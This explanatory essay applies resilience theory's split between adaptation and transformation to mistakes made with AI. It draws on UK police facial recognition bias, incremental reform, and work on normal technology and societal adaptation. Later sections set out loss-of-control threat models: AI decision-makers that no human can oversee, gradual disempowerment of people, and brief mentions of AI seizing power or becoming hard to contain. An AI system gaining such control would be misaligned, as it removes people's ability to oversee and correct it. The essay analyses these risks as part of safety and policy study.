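# Can Mistakes Made with Advanced AI Be Corrected by Adjustment, or Do They Require a Change of Regime?

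## What adaptability and transformability mean

Resilience theory is the study of how systems made up of people and their surroundings, such as fisheries, farming regions and cities, absorb shocks or give way under them. It grew out of ecology in the 1970s. Its researchers distinguish two capacities. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in a system to manage it while it stays the same kind of system. Transformability is the capacity to create a different kind of system. The distinction bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because a society may be able to correct a serious mistake with AI by adjustment, through better models and amended rules, or may need a change of regime, meaning a change in the basic arrangement of its economy or government. The founding texts concern lakes and rangelands, and few authors have applied their terms to AI.

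British policing offers a small, well-documented example of a mistake with AI. Forces across the United Kingdom can use a facial recognition algorithm from the company Cognitec to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. An official *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. When the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of the test searches. It also put forward the wrong person far more often for some groups than for others. Tom Quinn, reporting for the news site Digit, gave false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Police treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, and a trained operator and an investigating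 officer must both look at it before anyone acts.

The authorities could correct this in at least four ways. They could retrain the model or buy a better one. They could change the rule for its use, for instance by requiring a higher confidence score before the system reports a match. They could stop using AI for identification and leave it to officers and witnesses. Or they could replace the body that governs the technology.

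Most of these have some counterpart in what happened. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, bought a new algorithm, which its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises to forces from 2027. Police chiefs amended the rule in 2024 and reversed the change a month later. The government has announced a new watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction against a force. Withdrawal has had the least support. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *comments on the Government's response to facial recognition public consultation* come nearest to it, but they ask for a halt to expansion until safeguards exist, which would let current searches continue.

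### The stability landscape

*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in the system to influence its resilience. Transformability is the capacity to build a fundamentally different system once ecological, economic or social conditions have made the old one untenable.

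To sharpen these definitions, they describe a rangeland by its amounts of grass, shrubs and livestock. At any moment, these three quantities place the rangeland at one point in a three-dimensional space. From some starting points it tends towards plenty of grass and large herds, and from others towards thick shrubs and few animals. A region in which the system tends to remain is a basin of attraction, and the edge between two basins is a threshold. All the basins and thresholds together make up the stability landscape. Rain, prices and people's decisions constantly disturb the system, so it moves around within a basin and never quite settles at the bottom, the state it tends towards.

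Resilience has four aspects. Latitude is the width of the basin, or how far the system can change before it loses the ability to recover. Resistance is the depth of the basin, or how hard it is to shift the system. Precariousness is how close the system is to a threshold. Panarchy is the influence of events at larger and smaller scales, as when a shift in world markets upsets the farming of one valley. Adaptability works through the same four aspects, because people can widen or narrow a basin, make the system easier or harder to move, steer it away from a threshold, or manage the influences from other scales.

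A system can be both precarious and resistant to change. Human body temperature is very close to the lethal limit, but the body regulates it so strongly that it rarely crosses that limit. Walker and colleagues attribute this regulation to a hundred million years of natural selection, and they warn that managed fisheries and farms have not existed long enough to develop such controls. They do not discuss AI, but the same reasoning should apply even more strongly to an institution that adopted an AI system a few years ago.

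Their lake example shows what adaptability covers. Many lakes start with a wide basin of clear water and a small basin of turbid water with toxic algal blooms. As nearby farmers spread fertiliser and manure, phosphorus builds up in the soil. Over the years, the clear basin shrinks almost to nothing and the turbid one widens. A lake can end up in the turbid basin because the threshold has moved past it, even if its own state has hardly changed.

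Once the lake is turbid, there are two remedies. Managers can chemically immobilise the phosphate in the water, which pushes the lake back across the threshold but leaves the basins unchanged. Or farmers can change how they use the land so that soil phosphorus falls, which shrinks the turbid basin and expands the clear one. Walker and colleagues count both as adaptability. The chemical remedy looks more fragile, because it returns the lake to a clear basin that has almost disappeared.

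### Transformation, chosen and forced

Sometimes an undesirable basin becomes so wide and deep that neither remedy works. After decades of cattle ranching in southeastern Zimbabwe, the land had changed in ways that hurt livestock, and the terms of trade had worsened. A severe drought in the early 1980s set off a change that better ranching could not have produced. Many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, whose owners removed the cattle and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting.

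Walker and colleagues considered this a transformation because it changed the variables needed to describe the system, which now included wildlife and paying visitors as well as grass, shrubs and cattle. The people of the region had created a new stability landscape rather than moving to another part of the old one. The scale of management also changed, from the single ranch to the shared conservancy.

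Resilience researchers also distinguish deliberate transformation, which people in the system choose, from forced transformation, which circumstances impose on them. The ranches fall between the two, since the drought set the timing and the ranchers chose the form. The distinction matters because transformability is a capacity to create something, and a region whose farming collapses and whose people scatter has become a different kind of system without using that capacity. Similarly, a government might plan a transition away from a failing AI arrangement, or keep it until it broke down and then live with whatever was left.

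Delaying transformation is also dangerous. Walker and colleagues list salinised farmland, dammed floodplains and the suppression of forest fires as cases where societies became locked in and could not transform until it was too late. For AI, lock-in means that an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to reverse, even if most people want to reverse it.

### How the line between the two moved

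Under the 2004 definitions, a change counts as transformation only if the system needs new variables. Crossing a threshold is not enough. When managers restore a turbid lake to clear water, the lake crosses a threshold, but this still counts as adaptability. So does deliberately reshaping the existing basins of attraction.

Six years later, some of the same researchers defined the terms differently. Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), with Walker among them, describe adaptability as the capacity to adjust to outside pressures and internal processes while development continues within the current stability domain, or basin. They describe transformability as the capacity to cross thresholds into new development trajectories. The word "new" leaves a little room to argue about whether a lake that returns to an old state has transformed. But adaptability no longer includes a deliberate move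 out of the current basin, as it did in the 2004 paper.

A tax office that has handed most of its assessments to an AI system can be described by the share of returns the system handles, the number of staff who can assess a return unaided, and the backlog. Such an office could plausibly have two basins. In one, staff do most of the work and stay in practice. In the other, the AI system does most of it, few people still know how, and every attempt to switch it off produces a backlog that leads managers to switch it on again. An office in the second basin is dependent on AI because it can no longer do its job acceptably without the system, at least for some time.

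Suppose the office retrains its staff, puts up with a bad year or two, and ends with people doing the work again. The office has adapted on the 2004 definition, because the three variables are the same and only their values have changed. On the 2010 definition it has left its basin and crossed a threshold, so it has transformed. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about ending a dependence on AI and still disagree over whether adaptation was enough.

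Sometimes the disagreement is about substance, though. Returning to human work counts as adaptation in 2004 terms only while the old basin still exists. If the volume of returns has grown past what an affordable staff could handle, or if legislators have written a tax code so intricate that only software can apply it, there is no staffed office to return to. The government would then have to invent something new, perhaps a far simpler tax, which would be transformation under either definition. At the other extreme, an office that uses AI but could stop tomorrow without much trouble has no threshold to cross, and withdrawing the system is adaptation under both. Finding out whether a threshold stands in the way, and whether a workable arrangement still exists beyond it, is therefore more useful than settling the label first.

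More recent writers tend to use "transformation" in its broader sense. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform* describes adaptation as adjusting while a system's core functions stay intact, and gives phasing out dependence on fossil fuels as an example of transformation. Ending a whole economy's dependence on AI would be a close parallel, though the centre does not mention AI.

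MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022), in *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, reviewed the literature citing a 2006 paper by Walker and others that restated the older idea that transformation changes a system's variables and scales. They concluded that this definition "has not stood the test of time". They also found critics who doubt that one framework can serve both ecosystems and societies. These doubts matter for AI, where nearly everything of interest is social. Walker and colleagues had conceded in 2004 that the line between a closely related system and a fundamentally altered one "can be fuzzy", and that a stability landscape cannot adequately describe every system. For a tax office or a police force, the landscape is a way of asking about thresholds and return paths, and references to its "depth" do not imply that anyone has measured it.

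### Scale, and the four corrections sorted

Whether a change counts as transformation also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the planned British watchdog will consolidate and expand the work of existing oversight roles, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This transforms the offices it absorbs, which give way to a different kind of organisation, but it is an adjustment for the British state, because Parliament, the courts and the ministry all remain and are making the change themselves.

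It is still unclear how deep the change goes, even at the level of the agency. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, who holds one of the existing oversight posts, welcomed the single body but asked whether its powers would be clear and its resources would match its responsibilities. A merger that brought no new powers would hardly count as a transformation at any level.

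The two definitions sort the four corrections in the British case as follows. Neither paper covers police software, so this sorting is an inference from their wording. It assumes that the watchdog gets real new powers and that, where AI is withdrawn, an earlier way of working is still available.

| Correction | System in view | 2004 definition | 2010 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace the model | The face search service | Adaptation | Adaptation |
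| Amend the rule for its use | The face search service | Adaptation | Adaptation |
| Withdraw AI from the function | The search function, if it depends on AI | Adaptation | Transformation |
| Withdraw AI from the function | The police force as a whole | Adaptation | Adaptation |
| Replace the governing body | The oversight agency | Transformation | Transformation |
| Replace the governing body | The state | Adaptation | Adaptation |

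The entries for the state would change if the watchdog were more important. A police biometrics watchdog is one agency among hundreds. But if a single authority governed AI across the whole economy, and ministries, courts and companies had all come to rely on its decisions, replacing it could be a regime-level change.

Folke and colleagues argue that transformation at small scales can support resilience at larger ones. Larger systems can also undo changes in smaller ones. The 2004 paper cites Zimbabwe as a place where autocratic rule at a higher level reversed transformations in local systems. Similarly, a national government or a dominant supplier may pull a city or an agency back into using a harmful AI system it had given up.

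### When the resilient thing is the harm

In everyday speech resilience is praise, but the technical term is neutral. Walker and colleagues note that resilience "is not always a good thing." For example, a polluted lake can be highly resilient, and good management then means reducing its resilience.

The brief amendment to the British police rule shows how this can happen with AI. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the events from police documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher confidence setting, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

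In the theory's terms, the search service absorbed a disturbance and kept its function, structure and feedbacks, the most important of which was the demand for leads. Raising the confidence setting was like treating the lake with chemicals, because it moved the system but did not reduce the demand for leads, which brought the system back. A new algorithm might work more like the change in land use. If it finds suspects at a setting without significant differences between groups, as the official *Summary* reports from independent tests, investigators no longer have a reason to want the biased setting.

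One reversal is weak evidence of a deep basin, however, and the harm is hard to measure. The published figures do not show how many of the matches lost in 2024 were correct, so outsiders cannot tell how much the higher setting hindered real detective work. As for false matches, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that the number of people questioned after a false match is unknown.

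Adaptation can even prolong a bad arrangement. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators to check every match. This probably makes each search safer, but it also makes the old algorithm easier to tolerate. In his 2020 essay *A lesson in 'resilience'*, Brian Walker argues that when catastrophic change is coming, trying to adapt is "digging the hole deeper", and people should deliberately build a different kind of system. This advice is sound if the catastrophe really is coming, but if given too early, it would lead people to scrap arrangements that a modest repair could have saved.

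### Errors of deployment and errors of governance

The British case is far too small to count as a civilizational mistake. That term means an error in deploying or governing AI whose harm is society-wide and persists unless someone acts to correct it. A bad product that customers abandon within a year doesn't qualify, because the harm ends without anyone setting out to end it. Nor does a biased search tool in one public service, because its harm is too narrow. The same kind of error could qualify if it ran through hiring, lending, welfare and policing at once, and every institution had reasons to keep its system.

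Calling something a mistake also presupposes some agreement about what went wrong. The police documents present the stricter setting as the loss of a tactic that had worked. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's facial recognition, told the reporters that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. People who disagree about this will also disagree about which change was the error and which was the correction, and resilience theory offers no way to settle that disagreement.

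A deployment error is a mistake in where or how people use an AI system. The APCC, the association of Britain's police and crime commissioners, identified one in this case when it wrote that the technology had gone into operational policing "without adequate safeguards in place". A governance error is a flaw in the arrangements for preventing, noticing or correcting bad deployments. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said the laboratory shared its initial findings with the Home Office in March 2024. The data protection regulator learned of the bias about twenty months later. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the ministry and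 the police.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. A new algorithm may remove the bias, but it won't help the regulator find out about the next one. A better-informed regulator could have pressed for action in 2024, but somebody would still have had to fix or withdraw the software. Errors of governance are more serious for any society that hopes to adapt, because they weaken the people and offices that adaptation relies on.

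## The view that existing institutions can correct the mistakes

Many writers on AI policy expect societies to correct mistakes made with AI through existing institutions, such as courts, regulators, legislatures and the press. They don't claim that these institutions work well. Someone who holds this view would respond to the British police case by making sure that the data protection regulator hears about such cases sooner. In resilience theory's terms, these writers rely on adaptability. Few of them use the word, so classifying them this way is an inference from what they recommend.

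### Popper and Lindblom on small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for small reforms in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper's "utopian engineer" starts from a blueprint of the good society and rebuilds everything to match it. His "piecemeal engineer" looks for the worst existing evils, changes an institution to reduce them, and compares the result with what he expected.

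Popper preferred piecemeal reform mainly because it lets people learn. Every reform has consequences that nobody foresaw. If a government changes only the rules on sick pay and absences double, it has a good idea of what went wrong, but if it changes sick pay, wages, property and schooling in the same year and output collapses, nobody can tell which measure did the damage. He also thought that rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and that people with such power tend to silence the complaints that reformers need to find out about their mistakes. A piecemeal engineer might still end up making a large reform, but would not decide beforehand that the whole society had to be rebuilt.

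Applied to AI, this favours trying a system in one benefits office and repairing it there before other offices adopt it. It counts equally against banning AI across an economy all at once and introducing it that way, since either would change many things together and make it hard to trace any harm to its cause.

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, made a related argument in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). The textbook method was for officials to rank all their values, survey every option and pick the best, which Lindblom thought impossible for any complex problem. He defended what officials do in practice, which is to compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. They can judge what a step will probably do from similar earlier ones, and they can correct a small error fairly quickly. People can also agree on a step while disagreeing about its purpose.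 If one office overlooks somebody's interests, another office or pressure group will usually speak up for them. Lindblom admitted that the method has a serious weakness, because officials may miss an excellent policy that their past steps don't lead towards.

### Slow diffusion and the time to respond

People can learn from small steps only if the steps come slowly enough for them to see what each one does. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives reasons to expect that AI's effects will come this slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be enormous but to take decades, with people and organisations remaining in control.

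Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from product development, and both from the slower process by which organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and rearrange its routines. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of prediction that institutions use to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Electric motors took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

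They read the figures on generative AI in the same way. About 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and cover every kind of use, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI is spreading today in the jobs where a mistake would do the most harm.

They argue that slow diffusion helps because harm comes from deploying AI, not from inventing it. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged, probably in part because of automated trading. Automated trading continued, but regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices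 move too fast.

They therefore recommend resilience, which they define as acting in advance so that society can limit harms it did not foresee. Their definition closely resembles the one Walker and colleagues gave in 2004. They want to preserve a working democratic society, and a resilient society could well get rid of a harmful AI system to do so. They think many of their proposals would help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems, and shielding whistleblowers. They are more cautious about promoting competition, open models that anyone can download, and a variety of regulators instead of one. Dispersing control should help if AI is normal, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend dispersing control for now and want governments to stay ready to change course.

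They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls and bans on open models. Because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, they expect these barriers to fail and leave society unprepared. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) calls a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens firms not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

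An extraordinary intervention is different from a transformation, though. Suppose an AI system has wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits, and a parliament holds hearings and votes to rebuild the welfare service around human caseworkers. This might well transform the service, but it would not be extraordinary, because the harm has already happened, the restriction falls on the agency that caused it, and the legislature has followed its usual procedure. Conversely, a president could ban a single model by decree without changing any institution. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures therefore leaves room for some changes of regime, provided they come lawfully and in response to evidence.

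### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a procedure for finding measures against a particular harm. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. This is narrower than adaptability in resilience theory. Retraining the British police algorithm is adaptation in the resilience sense, but Bernardi and colleagues would class it as a change to the AI itself. They think society needs both.

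They describe harm as a chain of events. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it in a dangerous way, which causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. Defence tries to prevent that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For example, criminals may use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (remedy).

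Their example of losing control to AI decision-makers is a harder test, because nobody in it intends any harm. Institutions hand over more decisions because AI seems cheaper or better, until it replaces company directors, policymakers or military commanders. Its work becomes so hard for people to check that institutions use other AI systems to audit it. The first harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. AI might then make some decisions much worse than a person would have, even if it did better on average. People might also lose the ability to manage without it, and in the extreme case society could lose control permanently.

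For avoidance, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as medicines have to pass trials. For defence, they suggest mandatory human approval, rigorous audits of provisional decisions, deliberate attempts to defeat those audits, and research on making AI act as people wish even where people cannot supervise it. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, as competition authorities undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. Institutions could also pool incident reports to identify patterns of failure. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claims about how well the measures would work.

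In the tax office that gives most of its assessments to an AI system, avoidance is fairly easy while the staff still do the work, because a law can reserve disputed returns for them. After some years of automation, human approval may mean that a clerk clicks through hundreds of cases she no longer knows how to assess. Removing the system then requires an agency that can tell it is failing and employees who can take over, and both have become scarcer with every year of use. In the email example, the company can still plant false documents after its staff training has failed, but in the tax office, avoidance that fails for long enough also weakens defence and remedy.

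To choose among such measures, society has to keep repeating a cycle of three steps. Institutions first identify and assess risks, using information gathered before a system is developed and released, during its everyday use and from incidents. They then look for possible responses and compare their cost, effectiveness and side effects on beneficial uses. Finally, they implement the best ones and measure the results to decide whether to expand, change or drop each measure. This is close to Popper's method, but with more forecasting. Bernardi and colleagues call society's capacity to run the cycle "resilience", although it is closer to what Walker and colleagues call adaptability.

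### Measuring the capacity to adapt

A society that relies on its capacity to adapt would benefit from measuring it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so with indicators in three categories, as researchers already do for natural disasters. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding immediately to a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term, such as security standards and training.

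They applied the framework to Australia, looking at the risk that people would misuse AI in cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. The results were hard to interpret. One international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

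Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected comparable scores for other countries. Without that baseline, they could suggest improvements, such as better medical stockpiles and screening of purchases of dangerous materials, but could not say whether Australia was ready. For the same reason, a government could raise every one of its indicators and still not know whether it could correct a serious mistake.

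The paper considers including loss of control over AI but leaves it out because it finds the available definitions too undeveloped for measurement. For now, it also places transformative capacity under adaptive capacity instead of making it a separate category. Its examples of transformative capacity are AI tools for detecting biological threats and defending computer networks. Such tools might greatly improve a health service or a security agency, but each would remain the same kind of organisation, so the tools look like adaptation under both the 2004 and the 2010 definitions. None of the indicators measures whether a country could replace a failing AI arrangement with a different one.

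*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps by extending the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Its 16 indicators cover some of what the original framework left out about control, including how much an agent may do without human approval and whether someone can halt it. The paper checks 21 public documents from Microsoft for evidence of each indicator. Coverage was strong where safety and product strategy coincide, as with defensive security products. It was weaker where a commitment would conflict with commercial interests, as with binding limits, emergency shutdown, remedies for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. Public documents show only what a company discloses, and its practice may be better or worse.

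Simons and colleagues keep transformative capacity as a subcategory of adaptive capacity, and concede that this may understate how different the two are. They treat companies' transformative contributions as more extreme versions of adaptive ones. One of their examples is a platform for controlling AI agents, which could count as transformative if it led to the widespread use of trusted agents. By that standard, a company could make a transformative contribution by making society more reliant on AI. A society that had come to see its dependence on AI as a mistake would need the capacity to reduce that dependence.

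### Four premises

Adjustment can be enough only if something like the following is true, though none of these writers sets out the whole argument as a list of premises.

1. People notice the errors.
2. Someone independent of the error can act on it.
3. The action comes in time.
4. Small steps can reach the cause.

People may fail to notice an error when its harm is diffuse. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, far more so than smoking does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it has the same biases as news coverage. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of such databases by the Australian government. Popper's method is also hard to apply here, because it can trace a harm to its cause only when few things change at once, and many organisations are now adopting AI at the same time.

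Defenders of adjustment reply that governments can make errors easier to see through staged releases, mandatory reporting and controlled trials. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows that outside scrutiny can work. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, which they could check because hospitals record who develops sepsis. The reply is less convincing for a gradual loss of skill, because few organisations record how well their staff can still judge a case unaided.

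Lindblom expected most interests to have a watchdog somewhere, but AI could weaken the independence of many watchdogs at once if regulators and auditors came to rely on the systems they were supposed to check. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that decades of accumulated veto points and procedures had already hobbled the American state. Even measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing, had yet to lead to concrete federal action. Narayanan and Kapoor still want to repair normal policymaking, partly because every later technology will need it.

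That is a sensible aim, but it does not show that capable and independent correctors exist now. Popper himself accepted the use of force against a tyranny that prevented peaceful reform, if the aim was to make such reform possible. His argument for small steps depends on institutions that allow people to take them.

Whether correction comes in time depends on the kind of error. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can respond. Some damage may also become hard to undo as it grows. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a major disruption of the labour market could cause instability harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI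 continuous with earlier technologies.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their view of jobs but thinks that AI's dangers may emerge without warning, even to its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption by organisations does not hold back attackers who misuse AI, but they reply that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided experts for years, and defenders made them part of routine security work, although the early years of internet attacks were painful.

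In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity. One possible discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would produce superintelligence, because they think the main bottlenecks lie outside the technology.

Slow diffusion is therefore better evidence about mistakes that institutions make in adopting AI than about attacks or sudden jumps in capability. Even for institutional mistakes, a change that spreads slowly may also be slow to reverse. Factory owners took decades to reorganise production around electric motors and could hardly have undone this in a year. If the harm from AI becomes clear only after a similar reorganisation, people will have had plenty of time to respond but may no longer be able to reverse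 the change quickly.

Road safety is a favourite example of small steps that reached the cause of a problem. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay presenting Bernardi and colleagues' framework to general readers, describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, without anyone having to give up cars.

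But some harms may come from the basic arrangement of an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are concerned about "the current path of capitalism", in which people and companies use AI for their own ends and make existing inequalities worse. They propose familiar remedies, such as stronger safety nets, better protection for publishers, and taxes on AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. These might be enough. If they aren't, officials who consider only small departures from current policy may, as Lindblom admits, never look at the option that would work. Popper could answer that a piecemeal reformer can attempt more when smaller reforms fail, and will by then know more about why they failed. Some writers go further and hold that gradual steps can add up to a new system.

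Road safety supports this view if the mistake was that cars killed too many people, since adjustments such as seat belts and speed limits have corrected a good deal of that. These measures did nothing about another possible mistake, building towns where people cannot get by without a car, and by making driving safer they may have made that dependence easier to live with.

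## The view that some mistakes need a change of regime

Some writers think AI could leave whole societies like the car-dependent town. Regulators would keep making useful repairs while people steadily lost their say over the economy and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with sudden events, such as an attack with a new bioweapon or AI systems seizing power. The paper describes a slower process in which no AI system has to plot anything and each may do what its owner asked.

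They don't call for a change of regime in those words, and several of their proposals are ordinary regulation. But if they are right about how institutions work, adjustment could fail even in a country with competent and honest regulators.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees it. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally use for making an AI system act as people intend. They do not claim that present institutions are just.

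People keep institutions aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. They also do it without trying, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and she can afford it because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. States have needed people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. Cultures have depended on people too, since an ideology that destroys its followers eventually dies out. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

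AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other work. An AI system that matched people at nearly all mental work would leave them few other jobs to take. The deliberate forms of influence would then weaken too. A strike doesn't worry an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

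AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. A media company that profits from holding people's attention already has some reason to exploit their weaknesses, and AI would let it test far more ways of doing so.

A healthy part of society might rescue a failing one, as when a state restrains an industry, but influence between institutions can just as easily do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gained from replacing workers with AI could spend some of the gain on persuading legislators and the public to let it replace more.

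Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all this went far enough, people could no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. In the milder version, people would be richer than ever but have little say in how the economy or the government worked. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

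### Why local corrections may fail

Suppose a country's banks have handed lending over to AI, and legislators want a person to decide every disputed loan. Banks that comply lose customers to foreign rivals that don't employ people to review loans. The finance ministry collects much of its revenue from firms that have automated, so it wants them to grow. The legislators estimate the cost of the rule with software from the AI industry, and voters hear about the rule through news that AI selects for them. Even without corruption, everyone whose support the rule needs has a reason to weaken it.

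The watchdogs Lindblom counted on all still exist in this case, but the same change has affected what each stands to gain.

Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The repair to the economy works only if the state goes on serving people after losing one of its main reasons to do so.

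The warning signs may also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. The model illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast, but a government that waited for wages to fall before acting could have very little time left.

Kulveit and colleagues do not use the language of resilience theory, but it fits their argument well. The need for human work is one of the feedbacks that keep institutions in a basin where they serve people. As that need declines, the basin shrinks, much as a lake's clear-water basin shrinks while the water is still clear. Economic growth and public services might look excellent throughout. A rule about loans would push the system back towards the middle of the basin without widening it. A society would have to invent another feedback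 to keep people in control of institutions that no longer needed their work, and this would count as transformation under both the 2004 and 2010 definitions.

This argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms that nobody has yet observed in an AI-run economy. Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to develop measures for it, such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The claim that people's political influence depends on their work is especially open to doubt, since retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everybody else's work, so they don't show what would happen if the state needed nobody's. That is true, but it also means that direct evidence is hard to find, and the closest available comes from states that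 live on oil.

### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, on such states. Their essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. That is why states build schools and courts, and why technology companies have given their programmers free meals and laundry. An owner of AGI would earn money without these people and so have less reason to invest in them, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

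The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine think the curse arises because a government funded by oil or minerals needs only enough workers and roads to get them to the ports.

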